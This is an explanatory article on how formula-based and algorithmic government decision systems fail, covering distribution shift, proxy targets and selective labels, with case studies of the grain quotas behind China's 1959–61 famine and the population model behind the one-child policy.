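# Catastrophic failure of AI and algorithms in population management and government administration

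## What these systems do and why they fail in use

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, an official decision about a person. It may use fixed rules or a learned model, whose rules a computer has derived from past records. Governments use these systems to ration housing and care, set and check benefits, identify suspected fraud, and decide whom officials should visit, stop or detain. Governments also made decisions by formula before they had such software. Chinese officials in the 1950s took grain from villages by quota without using computers, and some of the gravest failures of government by formula involve only arithmetic short enough to fit on a sheet of paper.

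Many of these failures happen because officials build or test a rule under one set of conditions and apply it under another, and nobody notices the difference until many people have lost food, money, liberty or a child.

Government use of these systems is hard to count. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, collected 200 examples of AI from 11 areas of administration. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* describes long-standing systems of fixed rules, selective use of machine learning and little generative AI. It also cites two larger registers, which list nearly 1,500 uses in the European Union and about 700 in Latin America and the Caribbean. These counts are probably too low, since officials told the OECD that older tools may have become too ordinary to be reported as AI. The OECD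 (2025) also found that many of the newer projects are still limited trials and have not reached full-scale use.

### Formula, data matching, risk score, agent

When officials govern by formula, they write a rule once, and software or a clerk with a table applies it to everyone. Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which determine who qualifies for public benefits in those states, work this way. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems hand-coded and leaves open whether they count as AI. The typical fault in these platforms was a miscoded rule or a policy whose meaning changed when it was turned into code. But even a correct and readable rule can do damage. In the paper's example, a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity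 leave.

Many formulas rank people for something scarce. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analyze the strictest version, in which an agency serves everyone in the top category, then the next, until the supply runs out. Suppose there are 100 places in supported housing, with 80 people in the top category, 40 in the second and 200 in the third. Everyone in the top category gets a place, people in the second have an even chance, and people in the third have none. If a scoring error moves ten people from the third category to the first, the chance for people in the second drops to one in four, even though their own circumstances haven't changed. Moon and Guha prove that under such a ranking, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as the supply shrinks.

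Data matching means comparing records held by different agencies to find people whose entries disagree. A benefits office might compare its list of people who claim to live alone with the address register, and find a second adult registered at some of their addresses. The match doesn't show which record is wrong or whether the disagreement affects the claim. The second adult may be a lodger, or a former partner who moved out and never told the registry.

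A risk score is a number that ranks people by predicted likelihood of error, fraud, need or threat. In a learned score, a computer has worked out from past cases how much weight to give each fact about a person. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in a Pennsylvania county, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability, so an auditor can read the weights. A large neural network has no single weight for each fact, so an auditor must test it by feeding it cases and examining the results.

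An agentic system is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Rystrøm and colleagues say government use of these systems is still at an early stage. They give the example of Estonia's Bürokratt, which began as a hand-coded chatbot. Its developers are adding a large language model that can fetch information from public databases by itself, and in the long term they plan for it to direct the agents of different agencies. Errors become more serious when a system can act on them. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which only answered questions, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An agent that made the same error about the law could file a form or stop a payment because of it. Rystrøm and colleagues add that no current evaluation accurately measures how well such agents do administrative work.

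Distinguishing the types matters because a remedy for one may be useless for another. Anyone can check a formula by reading it, at least in principle, while a learned score needs testing on real people. Researchers also confuse the types. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that in 31 per cent of them, researchers motivated their work with one type of system and then studied another.

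*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reviewed more than 200 incidents from a public database and concluded that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities. The database depends on what journalists choose to report, so it is a poor guide to how common each kind of harm is, but it is enough to show that simple tools can do serious harm.

### Two levels of severity

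The word "catastrophic" covers two levels of severity, and switching between them within an argument quickly leads to mistakes. The lower level is severe, hard-to-reverse harm to many people. Harm is hard to reverse when later payment or correction cannot undo it, as with death, detention, a child taken into care, or births that never happened. A false debt that the agency refunds within a month does not meet this standard, though an eviction caused by that debt may.

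The higher level is catastrophe for a whole society, in which the failure leaves a country unable to feed, protect or govern itself and unable to recover without outside help.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025), a non-binding guide to assessing AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, offers some help in judging how serious a case is. It considers the scope, scale, probability and reversibility of harm. Its examples of scale range from a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees to a digital identity platform that controls access to social protection for more than 50 million people. But the number of people affected is not enough to judge a case, because locking 50 million people out of a platform for an afternoon does less lasting harm than taking a thousand children into care on the basis of a score.

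The OECD's term "AI disaster" comes near the higher level. *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, from the British trade body techUK, reproduces the definition: a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. This is a lower threshold than catastrophe for a whole society, since a disaster in one town could meet it, and so could a strain that the country eventually absorbs. A benefits scandal that ruins tens of thousands of families and brings down a cabinet still belongs on the lower level if the courts, hospitals and tax offices carry on as before. The OECD's terms also exclude catastrophes that don't involve AI. In its *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident requires the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so a famine that followed from paper quotas would not count, whatever the death toll.

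### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions used to build and test a system and those it encounters in operation. It takes several forms, which do different kinds of damage. A risk model estimates *p(y|x)*, the probability of *y* given *x*, where *x* is the recorded facts about a person and *y* is the truth the agency wants to know, such as whether a claim is wrong.

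The simplest form of distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes but the probability of each outcome for a given input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. In government, covariate shift usually occurs when agencies apply a model built on one population to another.

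If a model gives the right answer for 95 per cent of people in group A and 60 per cent of people in group B, its overall accuracy depends on the mix of the two groups. On a test sample that is 95 per cent A and 5 per cent B, its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 93.25 per cent. If the people it is then used on are half A and half B, the same model's accuracy falls to 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 77.5 per cent. For every 10,000 people, the number of wrong answers rises from 675 to 2,250.

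| | People in A | People in B | Wrong in A | Wrong in B | Total wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 9,500 | 500 | 475 | 200 | 675 | 93.25% |
| In use | 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 2,250 | 77.5% |

Errors more than triple, and group B's share of them rises from 30 per cent to 89 per cent. The model was always this inaccurate for group B, but the test average didn't show it because so few people in the test were from B. Reporting accuracy for each group would have revealed the problem, but only if the test included enough people from each. A test of 1,000 people with this mix includes only 50 from group B, and an accuracy estimate of 60 per cent from 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

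The second form is prior shift, in which the base rate changes. The base rate is the proportion of a population that truly has the property being looked for. What the true cases look like, *p(x|y)*, stays the same. Precision is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged, as opposed to false positives, who were wrongly flagged. When true cases make up half of the training files but only a few per cent of real applicants, precision can fall sharply even though the model detects true cases as well as before.

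Statisticians can repair some of this if they know the new base rate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that can decline to answer when unsure. Precision fell to 75.3 per cent when requests of a kind the system should have declined rose to 30 per cent of the total. Reweighting the data to the exact new proportions brought precision back to 93.5 per cent, but the system then answered only 45.5 per cent of requests. A benefits agency that made the same repair would need caseworkers to handle the requests the system declined.

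Concept shift is worse because the relationship between the facts about a person and the correct decision, *p(y|x)*, changes. If Parliament changes the limit on a claimant's earnings, for example, a wage that made a claim wrong in March can make it right in April. The claimant's file looks the same, so a check on incoming data can find nothing wrong. In *Available Guardrails*, repairing a modest shift of this kind required new, correctly labelled cases, and even then the system had to stop answering about half of its requests. After recalibration for a shift twice as large, it answered none. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a small shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3 per cent of the time.

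*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats change over time as normal for risk models built on tables of records, because of economic cycles and policy interventions. A government that changes benefit rules every budget therefore causes shift in its own models' data. Using a model can also change its data, because predictions can alter the behaviour they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates this effect, called performative prediction, from changes that would have happened anyway.

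How well a predictive model appears to work can depend on how it is tested. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) used council data from Bristol, England, to train models that predict crime rates in the city's wards, and tested them in two ways. One test held back a random fifth of the data. The other used 2016 to 2021 for training and 2022 for testing, which is closer to what a council would face. A simple linear model was off by about 11 crimes per 1,000 people on the random test and by more than 100 on the 2022 test. More flexible models remained accurate on average, but standard methods for evening out errors between wards of different racial and religious make-up succeeded six times on the random test and only three times on the 2022 test. These are small counts from one city, and no police force was using the models. But the possible causes that Bo and colleagues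 name are common to any public body: policy changes, the disruption of COVID-19, and a census taken once a decade.

Public bodies often buy systems that don't match the population they serve. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to train their own model, so they take one that a vendor developed for a different population and accept the vendor's performance figures. They cite a widely used hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked the tool, it missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital patients. If several agencies buy the same model, they are all exposed to the same errors.

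A pilot should catch this sort of problem, which is why the Council of Europe recommends phased introduction. But the people in a pilot may differ from those in the full rollout, and a pilot usually has more staff and attention per case. Results from one willing district with hand-picked caseworkers may not hold elsewhere.

### What the records leave out

Even with no shift, a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. Agencies can rarely measure what they care about directly, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. They use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and reports to a child welfare office as a proxy for abuse. But a family that teachers, social workers and police officers see often will be reported more than an equally troubled family with more privacy. A model trained on these reports predicts reports, so it can score well when tested against the same records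 even if it predicts abuse poorly.

A related problem, called selective labels, is harder to see because it consists of missing data. Outcomes often become known only for people who have already received a particular decision. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the standard example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge has released that defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that medicine met the problem decades earlier as verification bias, because doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test.

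For a benefits agency, the decision in question is which claims to investigate. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 claimants, and in each 200 claims are wrong. Inspectors have long distrusted North, so they check 1,000 claims there and 100 in South, and find 20 wrong claims in North and 2 in South. The agency's files now show ten times as many wrong claims in North. If its analysts do the easy thing and treat every unchecked claim as correct, they will mislabel the other 180 wrong claims in North and 198 in South. A model trained on these labels will rate North as ten times as risky as South, and its ratings will direct the next round of inspections to North.

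More data of the same kind does not help. In a toy case in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone it accepts turns out well. Retraining on those records alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, because the records contain no bad outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a policy can also look fair among the people it accepts without being fair across the whole population. An agency can calculate precision among the people it has investigated, but it cannot know how many cases it missed, or whether its hunches about whom to investigate were right, unless it also investigates some people chosen at random.

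### Why a state's error differs from a clerk's

Clerks also make mistakes, and many are prejudiced or tired. Liu and colleagues insist on comparing any system with what the office would do without it, which is usually to apply a mixture of manual rules and personal discretion. This is a fair comparison, and automated systems sometimes do better. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell sharply after the state introduced a risk score in 2017, though the score's effect is difficult to separate from that of wider prosecution reform. Because people and automated systems both err, the case against automation has to rest on how their errors differ.

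Automated systems can make mistakes much faster than clerks, and in much larger numbers. A clerk who decides 20 claims a day and gets one in twenty wrong makes one bad decision a day. Software with the same error rate can process a million files overnight and produce 50,000 wrong letters. The clerk would need about 200 working years to make that many mistakes. The software finishes the batch before any complaint, newspaper story or court ruling can interrupt it.

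These systems also repeat their errors. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a move from street-level bureaucracy, where the official at the counter uses judgement, to system-level bureaucracy, where designers write the decision rules into code. A person wrongly refused by one clerk could come back and see another, who might decide differently, but a faulty rule in code gives everyone with the same facts the same wrong answer, even if they apply again.

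In principle, a single correction to the software fixes every case, but somebody has to find the fault first. In Arkansas, software that set hours of home care for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. It miscalculated care for more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. Hoffmann reports that recipients complained throughout, but that neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

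Human reviewers are supposed to catch these systems' errors, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them less reliable. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that a testing company used to detect cheating in an English exam for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Over three years it flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious, a rate that should have raised doubts about the software. The company's reviewers then classified more than half of those tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas on that basis.

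People harmed by a government's mistake have few alternatives, because they cannot apply to a rival government for child benefit or asylum the way a customer rejected by one bank can try another. Moon and Guha note that public agencies often apply these tools to the people who depend most on those agencies. Liu and colleagues describe an imbalance in which a few officials can act on a prediction, while the many people it concerns can only respond, appeal or contest it.

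In practice, the citizen must prove that the system made a mistake. She has to do this with a letter and perhaps a phone number, before a deadline, while the agency holds the data, the code and the money. To win, she may need to guess which record is wrong, obtain it from a different office, and find years-old papers that nobody told her to keep. If even experts cannot interpret the system, the reasons she receives will be an approximation produced afterwards. If the agency has stopped her payments in the meantime, she must do all this without the disputed income.

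## Grain quotas in the Chinese famine of 1959–61

Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1959–61, most of them in the countryside. Economists have traced a large share of the deaths to how the government collected grain. Working without computers, officials estimated each region's harvest, subtracted what its people needed to eat and plant, and took the rest. When harvests fell, they did not recalculate the quotas in time.

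Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of nearly three. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites 16.5 million from the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million from Judith Banister and 45 million from the historian Frank Dikötter, whose count covers 1958 to 1962 and draws on internal party and police reports. Young children and old people died at the highest rates, and far fewer children were born. In the 1990 census, the group born in 1959 and 1960 was on average about 70 per cent as large as the one born from 1954 to 1957. In the worst-hit county it was less than 14 per cent as large.

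### How officials set the quotas

By the late 1950s, Chinese peasants had almost no food of their own. They farmed collectively, ate in communal kitchens, and could not legally store grain, trade it or move to a place that had more. If officials took too much grain from a village, the villagers could turn only to the state for food.

The government wanted all the grain beyond what people needed to live and farm, so it took a larger share from more productive regions. Officials fixed the quotas at the start of the year, dividing the national figure among provinces, then prefectures, then counties. They collected the grain in October and November, before the central government measured the harvest.

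Checking that measurement often took more than a year, so officials based the quotas on harvests from two or more years earlier. Meng and colleagues estimate what officials expected by taking the harvest from two years before and adding two years of growth at the recent average rate. If a province harvested 100 units two years earlier and its harvests had been rising by 4 per cent a year, the expected harvest would be 100 × 1.04², or about 108 units. Chinese harvests had risen almost every year from 1949 to 1957, so a calculation like this projected further growth and could not reflect a fall until the fall appeared in the records.

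The central government could not easily correct a quota during the year. A Standing Committee of about seven people made almost every decision about procurement. War had wrecked the transport network, most rural areas had no telecommunications, and reaching an outlying collective could take many weeks. The purges of 1957 sent many capable officials to re-education, leaving fewer statisticians to estimate the 1959 harvest. Mao Zedong also cut the committee's meetings from twice a week to six times a year.

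The rigid quotas made some sense, though, because Beijing did not know the size of local harvests, and local leaders had often under-reported them to keep grain back. A quota that ignores this year's report gives nobody a reason to falsify it, but it also stays the same when local leaders honestly report a failed crop.

### What a 15 per cent fall does

Two hypothetical regions have equal populations, and each person needs 60 units of grain to subsist. Region A expects to harvest 100 units per person and owes the state 30. Region B expects to harvest 150 and owes 80. Each region therefore expects to keep 70 units per person, 10 more than it needs. The harvest then falls 15 per cent below expectations in both regions, but the quotas stay the same.

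| Units per person | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 100 | 150 |
| Quota | 30 | 80 |
| Planned to keep | 70 | 70 |
| Actual harvest | 85 | 127.5 |
| Left after the quota | 55 | 47.5 |
| Short of subsistence by | 5 | 12.5 |

People in B go hungrier than people in A, even though they still grow 50 per cent more grain. The two harvests average 106 units per person, well above subsistence, so the regions have grown enough to feed everyone. Officials have taken an average of 55 units per person. If they had taken about 46, or 16 per cent less, both regions could have kept 60.

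If officials expect a harvest of *E* and mean to leave a region *c*, they set the quota at *E* − *c*. When the actual harvest is *H*, the region keeps *H* − (*E* − *c*), or *c* − (*E* − *H*), so the whole forecasting error, *E* − *H*, comes out of the villagers' food. Meng and colleagues call this error the production gap. When harvests fall by the same percentage everywhere, the gap is largest where officials expected the largest harvest. Region A drops below subsistence once its harvest falls by more than 10 per cent, and region B once its harvest falls by more than 6.7 per cent. Within those limits nobody starves, and officials have no reason to suspect that the quota is dangerous.

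The paper gives an example of two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of grain. After the harvest falls by 20 per cent, the more productive region has 94 tons, the less productive one has 107, and the city has its planned 134. People in the more productive region starve, even though the two farming regions together have slightly more than they need. Meng and colleagues believe something close to this happened in 1959, when China's harvest per head fell by about 15 per cent.

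### Where people died

Their first piece of evidence is that the countryside kept grain worth 2,329 calories per person per day after procurement in 1959. They estimate that people needed an average, across all ages, of 804 calories to survive and 1,871 for heavy farm work and healthy child growth. They extrapolated the survival figure from limited medical evidence and counted all the retained grain as food, though villages needed some of it for seed and animals. Even after a generous deduction for both, equal shares would probably have prevented mass starvation in the countryside.

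To find out who went without food, Meng and colleagues compared 19 provinces that had about 77 per cent of China's population and 87 per cent of the famine's deaths. They distrusted the harvest figures from the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialization and collective farming, which began in 1958. So they estimated each harvest from temperature, rainfall, suitability of the land, land area and rural population, using the relationship between these and grain output in other years.

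During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per head, a relationship that did not exist in ordinary years. In 1960, the worst year, a province that had grown 10 per cent more grain per head had about 2.7 per cent more deaths, other things being equal. By 1961, when the government had begun to respond, the relationship had disappeared.

Officials might have falsified the death records as well, so Meng and colleagues repeated the test in 511 counties, using the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth. Counties with better natural conditions for grain had fewer survivors born in the famine years. The quota rule predicts this pattern, but where people buy food in markets, one would expect hunger to be worst where the land produces least.

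They then estimated how many people would have died if every province's harvest had matched expectations, and compared the result with the actual deaths. The gap between expected and actual harvests accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's excess deaths, depending on what else the calculation allows for. An appendix that uses the officially reported harvests gives 29 to 40 per cent. If 32 to 43 per cent holds for the whole country, the gap accounts for between 5 million and 19 million deaths, depending on which estimate of the total death toll is used.

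Meng and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the estimates behind it are rough. Before an adjustment for city populations, the death rate is 13.6 per 1,000 where harvests roughly met expectations, 12.6 where they fell short by 10 to 30 kilograms per person, 16.3 where they fell short by 30 to 50 kilograms, and a little over 14 where they fell short by more. Death rates are higher when the gap is large, but they don't rise steadily with it. The share also includes deaths caused by late relief, because the slow flow of information that led officials to take too much grain also delayed them in returning it.

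The Soviet famine of 1932–33 may have followed a similar course. Meng and colleagues note that rural Ukraine kept about 1,671 calories per person per day in its worst year, by a conservative estimate, and that the more productive Soviet regions again had higher death rates. They suggest further research on the similarity, which they have not tested in the same way.

### False harvest reports

Harvest figures were inflated as well as late. In 1958, local officials began competing to report extraordinary yields, which the press called sputniks after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) recounts that a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat crop in June and that others had beaten it within days. By September, a report from Guangdong gave a rice yield equivalent to about 450 tonnes per hectare, while the true national average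 for grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes.

All 22 provinces listed in one study exaggerated the 1958 harvest. Jilin overstated its harvest by 13 per cent, while Sichuan reported twice its real harvest and Shandong about four times. The central government knew that the reports were inflated, but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, told Mao that, allowing for exaggeration, the country had grown 425 million tonnes of grain, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million tonnes.

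The false figures also made the next harvest smaller. Mao worried about what to do with the reported surplus and proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The way officials set quotas had also changed. From 1955 to 1957, they had fixed each plot's normal yield and quota for three years at a time. According to Fan and colleagues, officials began in 1958 to base procurement on the estimated harvest for the coming year, just as those estimates were becoming less accurate.

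Adjusting quotas to the reports faster would not have helped. Suppose officials had recalculated region B's quota from its reported harvest, still aiming to leave 70 units per person. If B had harvested 127.5 units per person and exaggerated by as little as Jilin, its people would have kept about 53 each. If it had exaggerated as much as Sichuan, the quota would have been 185, more than the harvest.

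Fan and colleagues dispute the view that the quota system was rigid. They argue that it could adjust when the central government knew about a crop failure, but that in 1959 and 1960 the government did not know. After the floods of 1954, the government cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain into the province. From 1954 to 1962, provinces with poor harvests generally had to hand over less grain, except in 1959 and 1960.

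Meng and colleagues also mention the relief of 1954, but say that it did not match the size of each region's losses. Their own figures suggest that the system was partly flexible. In ordinary years, for each kilogram by which the harvest fell short of expectations, villagers kept about half a kilogram less grain, and the state absorbed the rest. During the famine, they kept about 0.7 kilograms less. Both estimates are imprecise, and the difference may be due to chance, but they are consistent with a system that adjusted less when its information was false.

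Fan and colleagues studied grain movements to find out whether leaders in Beijing knew about the starvation. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials could sell some of the grain they had collected back to villages. Provinces with worse famine were already selling back more grain in 1959, but the central government's demands did not respond to the famine until 1961. Fan and colleagues infer that provincial officials knew about the starvation and hid it.

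The central government's figures would look the same if leaders had known about the famine and chosen not to act. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely, since the party depended on peasant support and Mao did eventually reverse course. In Xinyang, a prefecture where at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, local leaders stopped refugees from leaving, and word reached Mao only in October 1960. But Mao was responsible for much of his own ignorance. In July 1959 he had purged the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticizing the Great Leap, and few officials were willing to report bad news to their superiors after that.

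### Other causes

The harvest fell for reasons other than the quota rule. The weather, which the government blamed, played a part, but the Great Leap had also drawn some 41 million workers out of farming between 1957 and 1958. Collective farming had weakened the incentive to work for those who stayed. With a normal harvest, even a badly designed quota would have left most villages with enough grain.

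Political ambition led some provincial leaders to take more grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributes 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate to the political rank of provincial leaders. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee had more to gain from promotion than full members did, and they took more grain. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compares leaders ranked close to the dividing line between the two kinds of membership and also finds that rank affected procurement. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2022) finds that the unrealistically high yield targets Beijing assigned to counties according to their location also led to excessive procurement and famine.

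Meng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of zeal from that of the quota rule by adding several measures of zeal to their comparison, including the scale of earlier purges and the growth of steel production. Zeal then explained very little of the difference between provinces, and grain productivity explained much more. This is good evidence that the more productive provinces did not suffer simply because radicals ran them. It is weaker evidence about whether zeal caused the famine as a whole, because the effect of pressure that Mao put on all provinces at once would not show up in a comparison between them.

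Communal kitchens are a less convincing explanation for the pattern of deaths. They served large meals until the food suddenly ran out, and some economists blame them for wasting grain. But fewer people ate in them in the more productive provinces, where death rates were higher. The kitchens probably did more harm by leaving households without reserves than by wasting grain.

The priority given to cities is harder to set aside, because it was part of the procurement system. The government fed urban workers from the grain it took, and when it finally cut their rations, it usually kept the rations above subsistence. Meng and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the size of a province's urban population and its famine deaths, but this comparison between provinces is weak evidence on whether the countryside as a whole went hungry to feed the cities.

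Exports made the shortage worse. China exported a net 4.16 million tonnes of grain in 1959, its highest figure of the 1950s and 1960s, and about 2.7 million in 1960. The 1959 exports alone could have given nearly 22 million people 1,871 calories a day for a year. *The Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, which uses county records from 1953 to 1965, concludes that excessive exports aggravated the famine. But officials could export that much only because they had already collected it, believing the harvest was far larger than it was.

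These explanations overlap, so their percentages cannot be added up. If an ambitious provincial leader exaggerated his harvest, received a higher quota as a result, and then enforced it more harshly, each step could have contributed to the same death.

In 1961 the government drew down its grain reserves, began importing food and sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. It kept the quota system but cut procurement from nearly 30 per cent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. Harvests per head fell by 5 to 10 per cent several times in later years without another famine, though they never again fell by as much as in 1959. A lower quota would also have saved region B. If officials had planned to leave its people 82.5 units instead of 70, the people would still have had 60 after the harvest fell by 15 per cent.

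## The population model behind China's one-child policy

In the early 1970s, local officials in China who already had quotas for grain and steel began to receive quotas for births. Tyrene White (2016), in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*, describes this as an extension of socialist planning to human reproduction. By the end of the decade the leadership wanted a stricter limit, and in September 1980 the Communist Party called on its members to have only one child per couple. The scientific case for the one-child limit came from computer projections by Song Jian, a missile scientist. His model projected the size of the whole population at different levels of fertility. It involved no AI and was not used to make decisions about individual families, but the leadership used it to justify a rule for most of the country.

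### From missiles to births

Song had trained in the Soviet Union and specialized in cybernetics, the control of machine systems. UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), an extract from the journal *Science*, recounts that he worked in a missile laboratory under the patronage of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. In it, the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh says that sociology and demography were "essentially demolished" under Mao, while most defence scientists could keep working. When the leaders turned to population in the late 1970s, the engineers had computers and prestige, and few specialists were left to check their work.

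Song found the mathematics in 1975, when he visited Twente University of Technology in the Netherlands. In Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder recalled, almost fifty years later, telling Song over a beer about his group's study of population growth. The study used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target by adjusting an input over time, as a guidance system steers a missile by moving its fins.

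In Olsder and Strijbos's *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, *p*(*t*, *r*) stands for the number of people of age *r* at time *t*, and *μ*(*r*) for the death rate at that age. Everyone grows older at the same speed and some people die, so

∂*p*/∂*t* + ∂*p*/∂*r* = −*μ*(*r*) *p*(*t*, *r*).

New people enter only at age zero, where *p*(*t*, 0) = *u*(*t*). The number of births per unit of time, *u*, is the control input, and the problem is to find the schedule of births that shrinks a population to a chosen size as fast as possible. Without other constraints, the solution is to cut births immediately to their final level and wait one lifetime. This could leave too few workers to support everyone else, so Olsder and Strijbos required people of working age to make up a minimum share of the population throughout. Births then have to fall in steps, and if the required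 share is the highest the population can sustain, they cannot fall at all. Olsder and Strijbos set aside the social and political problems of managing a population, and their only lower limit on births is zero.

Song's other source was the Club of Rome, an international group whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* used computer simulation to warn that growth would outrun the world's resources. His group concluded from this literature that population growth was an emergency and that China had to stop it as quickly as possible. Greenhalgh, in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), says that Song modified the Club's work "boldly and arbitrarily". *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, a blog essay, disputes that the Club or Western scientists were behind the policy. Olsder's story is decent evidence that the mathematics reached Beijing from Twente, but it does little to explain why Chinese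 leaders wanted to use it.

### Births as a control input

A minimal version of such a model needs one line for births:

*B*(*t* + 1) = *W*(*t*) × *F*(*t*) / 35.

*W* is the number of women aged 15 to 49. *F* is the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have in her life at current rates. The formula spreads those births over 35 years and assumes that women are spread evenly across those ages. Each year, everyone who survives moves up one year in age. The women who will have children over the next 15 years have already been born, so a planner can reduce births in that period only by lowering *F*.

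A country with 200 million women of childbearing age and a fertility rate of 2.8 will have 16 million births a year. If a baby boom then raises the number of women to 280 million, births at the same fertility rate rise to 22.4 million, and fertility must drop to 2 to bring them back to 16 million. China's leaders feared such a rise, and their arithmetic was sound. Annual births had reached nearly 30 million in 1963, and *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) describes the one-child policy as mainly a defence against the moment when those children became parents.

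Song also calculated the fertility rate at which a population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. In *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women*, he put it at 2.17 births per woman for China and offered the result as a guide to policy. Chinese fertility had already fallen to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the 1970s, so reaching 2.17 required slightly more than one fewer birth for every two women.

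The case for one child rested on an estimate of China's optimal population. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that Song's group claimed the optimum around 2080 was 700 million or less, at a time when China had almost 1 billion people, and that only a fertility rate closer to one than to two would get it there. Planners can use an equation to calculate which fertility rate leads to 700 million, but whether 700 million is the right number depends on guesses about farming, technology and living standards a century ahead.

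The target for 2000 had a similar weakness. Deng Xiaoping wanted a national product of $1,000 per head by that year, and a group of leading scientists announced in 1979 that this required holding the population to 1.2 billion. An output that gives 1.2 billion people $1,000 each gives 1.5 billion people only $800, but this calculation assumes that the extra 300 million people would produce nothing.

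Above all, the equation treats *F* as a number the government sets. In a Chinese village, it depended on how many children couples wanted and how many they could have without being punished. Farming needed household labour. A daughter usually married out of the village and owed her first duty to her husband's family, so old people without a son risked destitution. The formula leaves all of this out, along with the village officials who had to enforce the limit and often wanted more children themselves. White adds that the scientists' data were faulty and inadequate. The census that counted 1.008 billion people was taken in 1982, after the decision.

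### From Chengdu to the Open Letter

In 1979 Song and his colleague Li Guangyuan presented six projections at a national population symposium in Chengdu. Guo and colleagues, drawing on Greenhalgh, write that these quantitative forecasts crushed the social scientists' more cautious arguments. Marketplace (2010), summarizing Greenhalgh's research, reports that Song "wowed" audiences at key meetings with computer projections. Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008) follows the group from Chengdu to allies in Beijing and then to Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders work.

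In February 1980 the *People's Daily* said that one child per couple was the "only and best way" to ease the coming peak in births. The party's Open Letter in September warned that the population could reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century.

### What families and officials did

Couples needed an official permit to have a child, and officials pressed women with unplanned pregnancies to have abortions. When persuasion failed, some officials destroyed houses, held relatives in custody or took women to clinics by force. In 1983, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilizations and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. To fill sterilization quotas, officials forced the operation on many women who had finished having children and were already using contraception reliably, so those operations prevented few births, if any.

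Fertility dropped in 1980, but instead of continuing to fall as planned, it rose again and then fluctuated for most of the decade. Planners were partly responsible. In the campaign of the 1970s they had pushed couples to marry late, but they neglected marriage age in the new campaign, and a 1980 marriage law made it easier to marry earlier. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, which accounted for at least 16 per cent of the rise in fertility in 1981.

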